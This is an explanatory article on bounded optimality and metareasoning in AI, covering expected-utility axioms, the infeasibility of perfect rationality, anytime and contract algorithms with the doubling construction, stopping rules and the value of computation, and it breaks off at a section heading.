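# Bounded optimality and metareasoning: standards of rationality for machines with limited computation

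## The expected-utility ideal and why no machine can meet it

Bounded optimality and metareasoning are ideas from artificial intelligence research about how a machine should act when it has too little time or memory to work out the best action. Metareasoning means choosing which computations to perform and when to stop and act. Bounded optimality is a standard for whole programs. An agent meets it if no other program that its machine can run would score better at the task. Researchers developed both ideas mainly in the late 1980s and the 1990s, in response to a standard that AI had adopted from economics and philosophy, the maximization of expected utility. Strong arguments support that standard, but no computer can meet it outside trivial problems.

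### Agents and task environments

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), by the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, provides a precise vocabulary for the subject. It defines an agent as any physical thing that can be viewed in terms of what it perceives and does. At each time step, the agent receives a percept, such as an opponent's chess move or a laboratory result, and produces an action. The agent function is the abstract mapping from everything the agent has perceived so far to its next action. It is like an enormous table with a row for each possible history of percepts. Doing nothing counts as an action, so the table has an entry even for steps at which the agent is still thinking.

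The agent program is the code that runs on a particular machine and produces an agent function, which includes the effects of any delays. A real machine can carry out only a finite number of instructions in one time step. If the program has not chosen an action by the end of the step, it outputs the null action or repeats the previous action. The agent's action just after a percept may therefore be a response to a much earlier percept.

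On a given machine, no program can produce certain agent functions. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible for a machine if some program that fits the machine produces it. They distinguish feasibility from computability, which requires only that some program eventually give the right output. Feasibility also requires the output to come at the right step, so far fewer functions qualify.

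A task environment is an environment, or a probability distribution over environments, together with a utility function, which assigns a number to the whole history of what happens. The utility function is part of the designer's statement of the problem. An agent may contain a copy of it but need not: a thermostat can do well by a utility function for comfortable rooms without storing one. To value an agent function, let it run in each possible environment, take the utility of the history that results, multiply by the probability of that environment, and add up:

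V(f) = Σ p(E) · U(f, E)

Here U(f, E) is the utility of the history that the agent function f produces in environment E. An agent is perfectly rational if its agent function has the highest V of all agent functions. At every instant, it takes the action with the highest expected utility given the evidence so far. Such an agent need not be omniscient, so it can lose a bet that was good on the evidence it had.

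### Expected utility and its four axioms

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with their probabilities as the weights. If action a can lead to outcomes O₁ to Oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and u gives the utility of each outcome, then:

EU(a) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

Suppose an operation brings full recovery (utility 1) with probability 0.8 and partial recovery (utility 0.5) with probability 0.2. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A drug that is certain to bring a result with utility 0.7 has an expected utility of 0.7, so the operation is the better choice under the rule.

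Why should an agent rank its options by an average, though? The usual answer goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and, in its best-known form, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. They started from preferences between lotteries, meaning options that yield certain prizes with known probabilities, and laid down four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
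- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when one mixes both, in the same proportion, with any third option.

According to the theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent can be represented as maximizing the expected value of some utility function. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility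 of 3/4. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the fixed points of a temperature scale, but once they are set, the traveller's preferences determine the utility of every other option.

The phrase "can be represented as" describes a pattern in preferences, so the agent need not calculate anything or hold a utility function in memory. The theorem leaves open what an agent should want. It gives neither absolute amounts of utility nor a way to compare one person's utility with another's. It also assumes that the probabilities in each lottery are given, whereas a doctor or a robot mostly has to estimate them. Leonard Savage extended the approach to that case in 1954, with a longer list of axioms from which both a utility function and a probability function follow.

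Philosophers defend transitivity with the money pump: an agent with circular preferences will trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small payment for A, so it ends up with what it started with and less money. Independence is more disputed, because of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble, although both options changed in the same way. No utility function fits both choices. The encyclopedia's companion entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to the theory, along with infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable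 goods and imprecise probabilities.

Those disputes are about whether expected utility is the correct ideal. Bounded optimality arose from a separate difficulty, which would remain even if every philosopher accepted all four axioms.

### Why no machine can meet the ideal

The definition of perfect rationality picks the best of all agent functions without considering the machine, so there may be no program on any real machine that produces that function. Russell and Subramanian argue that in a non-trivial environment there is none, because a program usually cannot compute the optimal action before the next percept arrives. This holds even when the problem is not especially hard, since any computation takes time and the world may change before it finishes. The exceptions are environments so slow or so simple that the delay does not matter.

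How far a machine falls short of the expected-utility ideal depends on how long the calculation takes, which can be very long. The formula uses probabilities, which AI researchers often store in a belief network, a graph with a node for each uncertain proposition and an arrow wherever one proposition directly influences another. In a medical network, the nodes might stand for diseases, symptoms and test results, and inference means computing the probability of each disease given the symptoms. The crudest method goes through every combination of values. Thirty yes-or-no nodes have about a billion combinations, which a machine that checks a billion per second can go through in about a second. With 60 nodes, the same machine would take more than 36 years, and doubling its speed would let it handle only one more node in the same time.

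Cleverer algorithms exploit the missing arrows and are much faster on some kinds of network, but they don't make inference fast in general. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* reports that Cooper showed exact inference in arbitrary belief networks to be NP-hard. Nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, though nobody has proved it. The result is about the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy. But Horvitz (2013), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a 1987 paper that went online much later, points out that the hard cases include multiply connected networks, in which more than one path joins the same two nodes, and that medicine often calls for such networks. He adds that before any inference starts,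 somebody has to decide which propositions to include and in how much detail, and the axioms don't help with that either.

The same problem arises in chess, which has no hidden information. Russell and Subramanian imagine tournament games between a personal computer and human grandmasters, where the perfectly rational agent function is the one with the highest expected points. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game before picking the best move is easy to write, but it does not implement that function. At nearly every step it outputs the null action, and it is still searching after it has lost on time. In the interview *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) describes the chessboard as a tiny, simple and fully observable slice of the real world, and notes that we cannot maximize utility even there.

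An example with invented numbers shows how delay can outweigh the benefit of a better decision. A program in an emergency ward must choose a treatment for a patient. The standard drug, given now, is worth 0.7. A complete analysis would find the operation described earlier, which is worth 0.9 if done at once. But the analysis takes hours, and the patient gets worse in the meantime, which lowers the operation's value by 0.3 to 0.6, less than the drug's 0.7. A perfectly rational agent would have ordered the operation immediately and got 0.9, but no program in the ward can do that. A rough analysis that finds a treatment worth 0.8 and loses only 0.05 to delay yields 0.75, which is better than both the drug and the complete analysis, even though the treatment it finds is worse than the operation.

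Horvitz drew this conclusion for real medical systems, where an approximation or a rule of thumb can have a higher expected value than the complete analysis when delay is harmful. He wrote that such pressures "convert the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics". The comparison still uses expected utility, but the calculation now includes the time spent computing.

### Calculative rationality

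For the field's first decades, AI researchers mostly left out the time that deliberation takes. They aimed for calculative rationality, which a program has if it eventually returns the action that would have been best when deliberation began. The exhaustive chess program and the complete analysis in the emergency ward both qualify. Russell and Subramanian remark that a calculatively rational chess program will choose the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

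Early AI researchers usually defined the "best action" in logical rather than probabilistic terms. John McCarthy proposed in 1958, and Allen Newell restated forcefully in 1981, that an agent should take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. McCarthy set speed aside because he wanted the young field to reach "epistemological adequacy" before "heuristic adequacy", meaning that a system should first be capable of the right answer in principle, and only later in practice. Russell and Subramanian think he was probably right for that period. They also note that the formal results on intractability had not yet appeared, and doubt that AI would have taken this approach if they had.

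McCarthy's ordering led to a method in which one designs a program that would be perfectly rational on an infinitely fast machine, then adds speedups and approximations until it runs acceptably on a real one. In 1987, Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman tried to save this method by suggesting that it be restricted to environments simple enough for calculative and perfect rationality to coincide. Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil argued strongly against this restriction in 1991.

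Russell objects to the method itself, because the best program for an infinitely fast machine may be a poor starting point for finding the best program for a slow one. In chess, the ideal program for an infinitely fast machine is short. It searches to the end of the game and compares the results, so it doesn't need a way to judge unfinished positions or to decide which lines deserve attention. On a real machine, those two parts account for most of the difference between a strong player and a weak one. The ideal program contains neither, so there is no version of them to speed up.

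Russell and Subramanian present this as a belief, without proof, and the history of chess programming does not settle it. Practical programs grew out of exhaustive search and kept its basic structure, but they cut the search off early and used an estimate in place of the missing result. The theory of the ideal program could not specify where to cut or how to estimate, and engineers worked that out largely by trial and error. The second complaint, that calculative rationality gives no guidance in the search for good programs, therefore seems better supported than the first.

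### Good's two types of rationality

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a more direct fix in 1971. He called the classical ideal type I rationality. Russell and Subramanian quote his definition of the alternative, type II rationality: "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, similarly described the problem in 1976 as finding the best decision after subtracting computational costs.

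To make the idea exact, Russell and Subramanian separate two levels of reasoning. At the object level, the program reasons about the world. In chess, it examines a position, looks at the moves available from there, and passes the resulting scores back up to the move being considered. At the metalevel, it reasons about which of these computations to run. A type II agent achieves the best combination of computations and action. When each chess move has a time limit, it runs the sequence of examinations that leads to the best move, out of all those that finish in time. In the emergency ward, it runs the rough analysis and takes the 0.75.

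The type II chess player would usually make the same move as the type I player. Russell and Subramanian call this agreement accidental, since further thought might have led the type II player to abandon the move.

Type II rationality improves on calculative rationality by taking into account the time and resources used in thinking. But the metalevel must itself compute to pick the best sequence of computations, and that can be harder than solving the original problem. In the emergency ward example, someone who knows all the figures can see that the complete analysis is a mistake, but the program can't, because it learns that the operation is worth 0.9 only by doing the analysis. Good's own procedure for controlling a chess search was far from optimal because it was simple enough to be nearly practical. Adding another level to control the metalevel creates the same problem at the new level.

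In *Defining Intelligence* Russell concludes from this that "the notion of rational action does not make sense for bounded systems". He argues that we cannot say what an agent ought to do when the agent cannot calculate it. That is perhaps too strong, since giving the drug at once was plainly a better choice than operating hours later, whether or not the program could know it. His positive proposal does not depend on this claim. Designers control individual actions and deliberations only through the program that produces them, and they can ask which program does best on average over the problems it will meet.

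### Four candidate definitions of intelligence

Russell and Subramanian describe four properties that AI researchers might adopt as their goal, and so as their definition of intelligence. The properties differ in what the designer optimizes.

- Perfect rationality: the agent takes, at every instant, the action with the highest expected utility given the evidence so far.
- Calculative rationality: the agent eventually returns the action that would have been best when its deliberation began.
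- Metalevel rationality, which is Good's type II: the agent finds the best combination of computations and action for each decision, with the cost of the computations counted.
- Bounded optimality: the agent's program does at least as well in its task environment as any other program that its machine can run.

Work on metareasoning and bounded optimality began in several places. Simon had long objected that real economic actors have limited time and ability to deliberate, and under the name of bounded rationality he studied agents that stop at the first option good enough for them. In 1987 Horvitz described flexible algorithms, whose results improve as they run, and used the term bounded optimality for the best use of computation given the expected problems and the limits on resources. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced anytime algorithms, which are very similar to Horvitz's flexible ones,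 in 1988. A year later Russell and Eric Wefald published a general method by which a program can estimate, with little computation, how a single computation will affect its choice of action. In 1991 they defined an agent as boundedly optimal if its program solves the constrained optimization problem presented by its architecture.

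## Anytime algorithms

An anytime algorithm can be interrupted at any moment and still give a usable answer, which tends to improve the longer the algorithm runs. In an emergency ward, a doctor could act on the answer it has found so far instead of waiting hours for a complete analysis that gives no answer until it finishes.

The term "anytime algorithm" comes from Dean and Boddy (1988). *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* describes a robot that must classify each object on a conveyor belt before it reaches the end. Someone hidden behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. Suppose it has ten seconds per object when the belt is quiet and two when it is busy. A classifier that always takes five seconds leaves half the available time unused when the belt is quiet and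 fails to finish in time when it is busy.

Dean and Boddy require that an anytime algorithm can be suspended and resumed with negligible overhead, that it returns some answer whenever it is stopped, and that its answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. Many older algorithms already met these conditions, including numerical methods that refine an approximation step by step and game searches that look a variable number of moves ahead. Dean and Boddy's new idea was to treat the quality of the answer as a function of time and to plan with that function.

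Horvitz, whose flexible algorithms follow the same idea, objected to the common assumption in the theory of algorithms that a result has its full value if the program finishes and no value otherwise. If a program has narrowed the probability of a disease to between 0.6 and 0.8 before finishing, that may be enough for a doctor to start treatment.

### Performance profiles

An algorithm's performance profile is the quality of its answer as a function of its running time. The measure of quality depends on the task. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) lists certainty (the probability that the answer is correct), accuracy (how close the answer is to the exact one) and specificity (how detailed the answer is).

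A conventional program has a one-shot profile, which stays at zero until the program finishes and then jumps to its final value. Dean and Boddy concede that such a program does well if the time available hardly varies, since its designer can tune it to the usual deadline. Other profiles rise in a straight line, either indefinitely or up to a maximum. The most useful profiles for the theory have diminishing returns, meaning each extra second adds no more than the one before.

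Horvitz set out what a designer should want from such a curve. He measured net value, meaning the value of the answer after allowing for the cost of waiting for it, and asked for these properties:

- Value dominance: over some range of running times, more computation always brings more net value.
- Value continuity: a slightly smaller allowance of time causes only a slightly smaller value. Horvitz calls the resulting gradual decline graceful degradation. Real programs work in discrete steps, so he also accepts a limit on the size of the jumps.
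- Convergence: given enough time for the complete analysis, the system returns an answer as good as that analysis would give.

Horvitz also wanted the system to choose the available strategy with the highest net value. His example is an intensive-care system that must estimate the probability of a lung condition before deciding on a costly treatment. It could use simulation, which draws random cases from the full model and gives a steadily more precise estimate, or a simplified model, which gives a rough estimate sooner but improves less afterwards. His curves have no numerical values, so the numbers below are invented to fit them. The two right-hand columns show the fraction of an answer's value that remains after the delay.

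| Minutes | Value from simulation | Value from simplified model | Fraction left, stable patient | Fraction left, failing patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

For the stable patient, it is best to simulate for four minutes, which yields a net value of 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70. Eight minutes would give a more precise probability but a net value of only 0.67. If the patient starts to fail, simulation can yield at most 0.30, while the simplified model yields 0.40 after one minute. The algorithms behave as before, but delay now does more harm, which changes both the better algorithm and the best time to stop.

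### Contract algorithms and the doubling construction

A contract algorithm trades time for quality but needs its running time as an input, which it uses to set internal parameters such as the fineness of the grid it lays over a map. If it is interrupted before that time is up, it may have no result. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, add that it may also have trouble using extra time if the deadline is extended. They still see value in contract algorithms because these are often more intuitive to design, use simpler data structures and are easier to maintain. Many researchers count contract algorithms as one kind of anytime algorithm and call the other kind interruptible.

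In 1991 Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed how to build an interruptible algorithm from any contract algorithm. The interruptible algorithm runs the contract algorithm for 1 unit of time, then restarts it from scratch for 2 units, then 4, then 8, and so on. When interrupted, it returns the answer from the longest completed run.

These runs end at times 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31. If the interruption comes at time 30, the 16-unit run still needs one more unit, so the agent has only the answer from the 8-unit run. With advance notice of the deadline, it could have spent all 30 units on a single run, which is 30/8 = 3.75 times as long.

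The ratio never reaches 4. All the runs up to length 2ᵏ take 1 + 2 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 units together. The run of length 2ᵏ supplies the agent's answer from that moment until the next run ends, at time 2ᵏ⁺² − 1. The worst time for an interruption is just before that end, when the ratio of elapsed time to the length of the last finished run approaches:

(2ᵏ⁺² − 1) / 2ᵏ = 4 − 1/2ᵏ

At any time t after the first run, then, the agent has an answer from a run longer than t/4. A machine four times faster makes up for this loss. By time 30, it has done 120 units of work, where one unit is the work the slower machine does in one unit of time. It has finished the 32-unit run, which ends after 63 units in total, but not the 64-unit run, which ends after 127. If longer runs never give worse answers, its 32-unit answer is at least as good as the 30-unit answer the slower machine could have produced with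 advance notice of the deadline.

The worst-case factor is called the acceleration ratio. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) defines it by comparison with an ideal algorithm that knows the interruption time in advance, and *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) interprets it as a trade-off between processor speed and resilience to interruptions. A schedule has no answer until its first run ends, so it can't guarantee anything for arbitrarily early interruptions. The theory therefore assumes either that no interruption comes before the first run ends or that the schedule begins with an infinite series of ever shorter runs.

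### Whether a smaller factor is possible

On a single processor, no schedule does better than 4. Bernstein and colleagues credit the proof to *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing, 1999) and give a more general proof of their own, which is short for the single-processor case.

Take any schedule of ever longer runs with lengths x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and let r be its acceleration ratio. Let Hₖ be the total time of the first k runs. Just before run k + 1 ends, nearly Hₖ₊₁ units have passed and the best answer comes from run k, so Hₖ₊₁ can be at most r·xₖ. Since xₖ = Hₖ − Hₖ₋₁, dividing both sides by Hₖ gives:

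pₖ₊₁ ≤ r · (1 − 1/pₖ), where pₖ = Hₖ / Hₖ₋₁

Here pₖ is the factor by which run k increases the total time. If r is below 4, p² − rp + r is positive for every p, so the right-hand side is always smaller than pₖ. The growth factor would therefore have to shrink with every run. Since it cannot fall below 1, it would approach a limit p satisfying p ≤ r(1 − 1/p), which the same algebra rules out. If r equals 4, the only possible limit is p = 2, the growth factor that doubling approaches.

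*Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that, under very mild assumptions, doubling is the only way to achieve a ratio of 4, apart from the choice of starting length. To improve on that ratio, a designer needs more hardware or some information about the deadline. Bernstein and colleagues prove that the best ratio with m processors is (m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) / m, which is 4 for one processor, about 2.6 for two and about 1.4 for ten. In the optimal schedule, the processors take turns to start runs, and each run is (m + 1)^(1/m) times as long as the one before.

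Information about the deadline helps less reliably. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, report that a correct prediction of the interruption time lowers the ratio to 2, while the guarantee of 4 still holds if the prediction is wrong. The designer picks a starting length so that one run ends exactly at the predicted time, and that run takes up half of the total time. But if the interruption comes a moment early, the agent has only the previous run, which is half as long, and the ratio returns to nearly 4. If the designer has a probability distribution over deadlines instead of a single prediction, the best ratio a schedule can guarantee under that distribution is 4 ln 2, or about 2.77. For the least favourable distribution, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that errors in the prediction gradually reduce this advantage.

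In practice the factor of 4 probably overstates the loss. Under doubling, the ratio varies between about 2 and 4, and it is near 4 only just before a run ends. Pos built a system for finding faulty components as a contract algorithm, and Zilberstein reports that converting it to an interruptible one slowed it by a measured factor of about 2. A fourfold loss of time also need not reduce quality fourfold, since with strongly diminishing returns the last three quarters of a run may add very little.

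### Dividing time among problems and components

A robot with several objects on its belt must also decide how to divide its computing time among them. Dean and Boddy call this deliberation scheduling. For profiles with diminishing returns, their procedure cuts time into small slices and works backwards from the last deadline. It gives each slice to the object that would gain most from it, out of those whose deadlines have not passed by then.

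A scheduler can achieve a higher total quality by allocating time backwards from the last deadline than by working forwards. Suppose objects A and B have the same profile, in which quality after t seconds is 1 − (1/2)ᵗ. Object A reaches the end of the belt in two seconds and B in four. A scheduler that works backwards first gives B the last two seconds, since only B can use them. A then gains more than B from the first two seconds, so A gets those. Each object reaches a quality of 0.75, for a total of 1.5. A scheduler that worked forwards would split the first two seconds evenly, because at that point both objects gain equally. A would end with one second and B with three, for a total of 0.5 + 0.875 = 1.375.

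The procedure gets arbitrarily close to the optimum if the time slices are small enough, but it assumes that the total value is the sum of the values of the individual responses. That assumption fails if the robot has to fit object A into object B. Dean and Boddy also ignore the time spent on scheduling, because they consider it negligible for a small number of objects.

Zilberstein studied how to divide time among the components of a single system when some components use the output of others. In his example of a speech recognizer, one component classifies the speaker by gender and accent, another proposes utterances, and a third checks which make linguistic sense. Giving the classifier more time improves the input to the later components but leaves them less time. He therefore gave each component a conditional performance profile, which specifies the expected quality of its output for each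 running time and input quality.

He works out a simple case with two components in which the quality of the output is the sum of their separate qualities. If the first component runs for x of the t units available, the total is:

Q = (1 − e^(−λ₁x)) + (1 − e^(−λ₂(t − x)))

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ determine how quickly each component improves. The total is highest where an extra moment would be worth the same to both components, and solving for that point gives:

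x = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂t) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

With λ₁ = 2, λ₂ = 1 and t = 3, the first component gets about 1.23 units of time and the second about 1.77. The component that improves faster gets less time because it soon has little left to gain. With very little time, the pattern reverses. When the total is below about 0.35 units, the formula would give the second component a negative share, so the first should get all the time.

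For larger systems, finding the best division of time is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. Zilberstein instead optimizes each module using only the profiles of its immediate parts, then treats the module as a single part of the next one up. He proves that this gives the best overall division, in time proportional to the size of the program, if no two modules share a component, better input always gives better output, and the number of inputs to each module stays below a fixed limit. He considers the conditions on inputs reasonable and the ban on sharing somewhat restrictive. If two modules use the output of the same vision component, time spent on vision helps both, so the method cannot optimize them separately. For such systems he has only approximate methods, which may not find the best division.

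### When to stop

If a designer can predict both the quality of the answers and the cost of time, nothing that happens during the run can change the best running time. The designer can find it in advance by maximizing the value of the answer minus the cost of the time, and a contract algorithm will do. Zilberstein points to other settings, such as intensive care, stock trading and driving on a highway, where events keep changing what an answer is worth. There he recommends an interruptible algorithm and a monitor that repeatedly checks whether to go on. The monitor computes the value of computation for a further short interval Δt:

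VOC = V(t + Δt) − V(t) − Cost(t, t + Δt)

V(t) is the expected value of acting on the answer available at time t, before any deduction for the time used. The monitor continues the computation as long as the value of computation (VOC) is positive. For example, suppose three successive minutes raise V from 0.50 to 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, and the deduction is 0.06 per minute. The first two minutes add 0.20 and 0.10, which are both more than 0.06. The third would add only 0.05, so the monitor stops after two.

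Zilberstein proves that this rule is optimal for very short intervals if the answer improves with diminishing returns and the harm from each further unit of delay never decreases. Under these conditions, if the improvement from the next interval doesn't justify the delay, the improvement from any later interval won't either.

Without diminishing returns, the rule can end deliberation too soon. Suppose a planner has a plan worth 0.50 and again loses 0.06 for each minute it deliberates. In the next minute, it will tidy the plan and raise its value to 0.52. In the minute after that, it has an even chance of finding a plan worth 0.90, and otherwise nothing changes. Under the rule, the planner compares a gain of 0.02 with a loss of 0.06 and stops at once.

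Eric Hansen and Zilberstein dealt with this short-sightedness in 2001 by means of dynamic programming, a method that solves a series of decisions by starting from the last one. They replaced the ordinary performance profile with one that contains the probability of each future quality given the quality now. If U(q, t) is the utility of acting at time t on an answer of quality q, the value of being in that position is the better of stopping and going on:

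V(q, t) = max { U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) · V(q′, t + Δt) }

For the planner, continuing after the first minute is worth 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.52 − 0.06 = 0.65, which is more than the 0.52 from stopping there. At the start, running the first minute is therefore worth 0.65 − 0.06 = 0.59, which is more than the 0.50 from acting immediately, so the planner should continue.

The calculation produces a table with a decision for each combination of quality and time. A designer can compute the table before the system runs, so the monitor only has to look up the entry for the current quality and time. Hansen and Zilberstein also included the cost of checking, so the table can specify how long to run before the next check. The method assumes that current quality is all the monitor needs to predict future quality, so two runs with the same quality get the same forecast even if one has been improving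 steadily and the other has not improved for an hour.

### Anytime A*

A* is a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network. It keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet explored from, and always explores next from the place n with the lowest value of g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the length of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) estimates the remaining distance, for example as the straight-line distance to the goal. If h never overestimates, the first complete route that A* selects is the shortest. A* returns no route before then, so its profile is one-shot.

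Weighted A* instead ranks places by g(n) + w·h(n), with w greater than 1. The larger weight favours places that seem close to the goal, which usually leads to a complete route much sooner. The cost of that route is at most w times the lowest possible cost C*. When the algorithm selects a complete route of cost C, some place n on the cheapest route is still on the list with its correct g(n), and it ranked no better than the selected route. It follows that:

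C ≤ g(n) + w·h(n) ≤ w·(g(n) + h(n)) ≤ w·C*

Hansen and Rong Zhou's 2007 version of Anytime A* continues the weighted search after finding this first route. It replaces its route whenever it finds a cheaper one, and discards every place whose ordinary g + h is at least the cost of the current route. When no places are left, the current route is optimal. Hansen and Zhou tried the method on sliding-tile puzzles, planning problems and the alignment of biological sequences.

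As it runs, the search also gives an upper bound on its error, because no undiscovered route can be shorter than the lowest g + h on the list. Suppose the first route is 130 km long and the lowest g + h is 104 km. The route is then at most 25% longer than the best one, because 130/104 = 1.25. If further search finds a 112 km route and the lowest g + h rises to 107 km, the new route is less than 5% longer than the best one.

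Zilberstein reports results for another anytime route-finder, part of a simulated robot navigation system. It quickly draws up a coarse plan and then replans one segment after another in more detail. It found paths about 10% longer than the shortest in roughly 30% of the time a standard search took to finish. This is one result in simulation, but it suggests that an algorithm can be made interruptible without losing much quality.

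### Measuring quality and predicting it

The stopping rule depends on the quality of the current answer, but for many tasks a program cannot measure that quality while it is running. Zilberstein, for example, defined the quality of a robot's plan by comparing the resulting path with the shortest path. The robot does not know the shortest path while it is planning, so its monitor must rely on the average quality of earlier plans after the same amount of time. By contrast, anytime A* can compute a limit on its error during the search, and simulation can estimate its precision from the spread of its samples. A program that writes a summary or proposes a diagnosis often has no such measure. Without one, it cannot even ensure that its answer never gets worse, because the usual method is to keep the best answer so far, which requires comparing answers.

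A related weakness of performance profiles is that designers estimate them by running the algorithm on sample problems, and the next problem may be different. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm's profile on a particular problem is generally unknown. Even a correct average can mislead. Suppose that half of all problems take one second to solve and the other half take 100, and that quality is 0 until a problem is solved and 1 afterwards. The average profile is flat at 0.5 from the first second to the hundredth, although no single run has a quality of 0.5. Conditional profiles help if something measurable, such as the quality of the input, separates the easy problems from the hard ones. The doubling construction avoids the difficulty because its guarantee holds for any profile that never falls, but it only guarantees performance relative to the same contract algorithm, which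 may itself be poor. Horvitz noted that simulation, though flexible, converged intolerably slowly in many realistic cases.

All these methods also control only how long the algorithm runs, not which steps it takes. In anytime A*, the monitor can end the search, but a fixed formula determines which place to explore next, even when exploring it could not change the route.

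## The value of a computation

A program needs to estimate the value of each computational step to choose which steps to run and when to stop. A step is useful if it leads to a better action, but the time it takes counts against it. A designer can therefore rate a step in the same units as an action in the world, by its effect on expected utility.

### From information to analysis

The idea began with the value of information bought from outside. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), the decision analyst Ronald Howard considered a construction company that is bidding for a contract and could pay for inside knowledge. Suppose, with invented figures, that a high bid brings a profit of $3 million if it wins, while a low bid is sure to win and brings $1 million. The high bid has an even chance of winning, so its expected profit is $1.5 million and the company should make it. If a spy can find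 out whether a rival has bid less than the high bid, the company can bid high when that would win and low otherwise, for an expected profit of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = $2 million. The spy's report is therefore worth up to $0.5 million. If the low bid brought no profit, the report would be worth nothing, because the company could do no better than to bid high whatever the spy found.

Matheson (1968), in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, applied this reasoning to analysis itself. He starts from a primary decision and several procedures for studying it in more detail. Each procedure provides information about the decision's uncertain quantities, and the analyst compares the procedures to find the most economic one. In the same year, I. J. Good proposed using decision theory to control a chess program's search. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce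 Resources*, credit Good with bringing the approach to machine intelligence and trace his two types of rationality to a 1952 paper.

A computation is like a spy, except that a spy reports a new fact, while a computation only works out consequences of what the program already has in memory. A perfectly rational agent has already drawn all those consequences, so a computation would be worth nothing to it. A real program cannot determine the result of its next computation without running it, but it can treat the result as uncertain and assign it probabilities based on experience with similar computations.

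### The formula

Let α be the action that looks best now, α_S the action that will look best after computation S, and C(S) the cost of running S. The value of the computation is:

VOC(S) = E[U(α_S)] − U(α) − C(S)

The monitor of an anytime algorithm uses the same formula to decide whether to continue. Here the program applies the formula to each available computation, so it can also decide which to run.

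Suppose a program must choose between move A, which has a utility of 0.5, and move B, which has a utility of either 0.6 or 0.2 with equal probability. B's expected utility is 0.4, so A is the current best move. A computation would reveal B's actual utility. Half the time this is 0.6 and the program switches to B, and otherwise it keeps A. Its expected utility with the computation is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. This is 0.05 more than without it, so the computation is worth running only if the resources it uses reduce utility by less than 0.05.

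If B were worth 0.45 or 0.35, its average would still be 0.4 and the program would still be uncertain about it. But A would be better in both cases, so no result would change the choice. The gain would therefore be zero, and even a very short computation would waste time.

A computation can also be valuable by showing that the program's preferred move is worse than it estimated. Suppose B is certain to be worth 0.4, and A is equally likely to be worth 0.7 or 0.3. If the computation shows that A is worth 0.3, the program switches to B. The value it expects to get falls from 0.5 to 0.4, but it gains 0.1 by switching because A would have brought only 0.3. This happens half the time, so the expected gain from the computation is again 0.05.

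### Horvitz's comprehensive value

Horvitz had given this balance a general form in 1987. He called the net expected utility of running a method its comprehensive value, and split it into two parts. The object-related value comes only from better information about the problem, such as the likelihood of each outcome of a treatment. The inference-related value covers the harm done by the computing itself. Delay is the obvious example, but Horvitz also counted the cost to a physician who cannot understand why the system recommends something. He wrote the relation as:

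V_c = F(V_o, V_i, φ)

V_c is the comprehensive value, V_o and V_i are its object-related and inference-related parts, and φ stands for anything in the problem that links the two. When the two parts add, the value of a computation is the rise in object-related value minus the rise in cost, as in the formula above. They do not always add. In the intensive-care table of the previous section, delay multiplied the value of an answer by a fraction, so each minute of delay removed more value when the answer was worth more.

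The split lets a designer assess the value of a more precise probability separately from the harm of waiting for it. The value follows from the medical decision, while the harm depends on the patient's condition and on judgements that an experienced physician can supply in advance. Horvitz was working with physicians in intensive care and tissue pathology to obtain such figures.

### A decision about a ventilator

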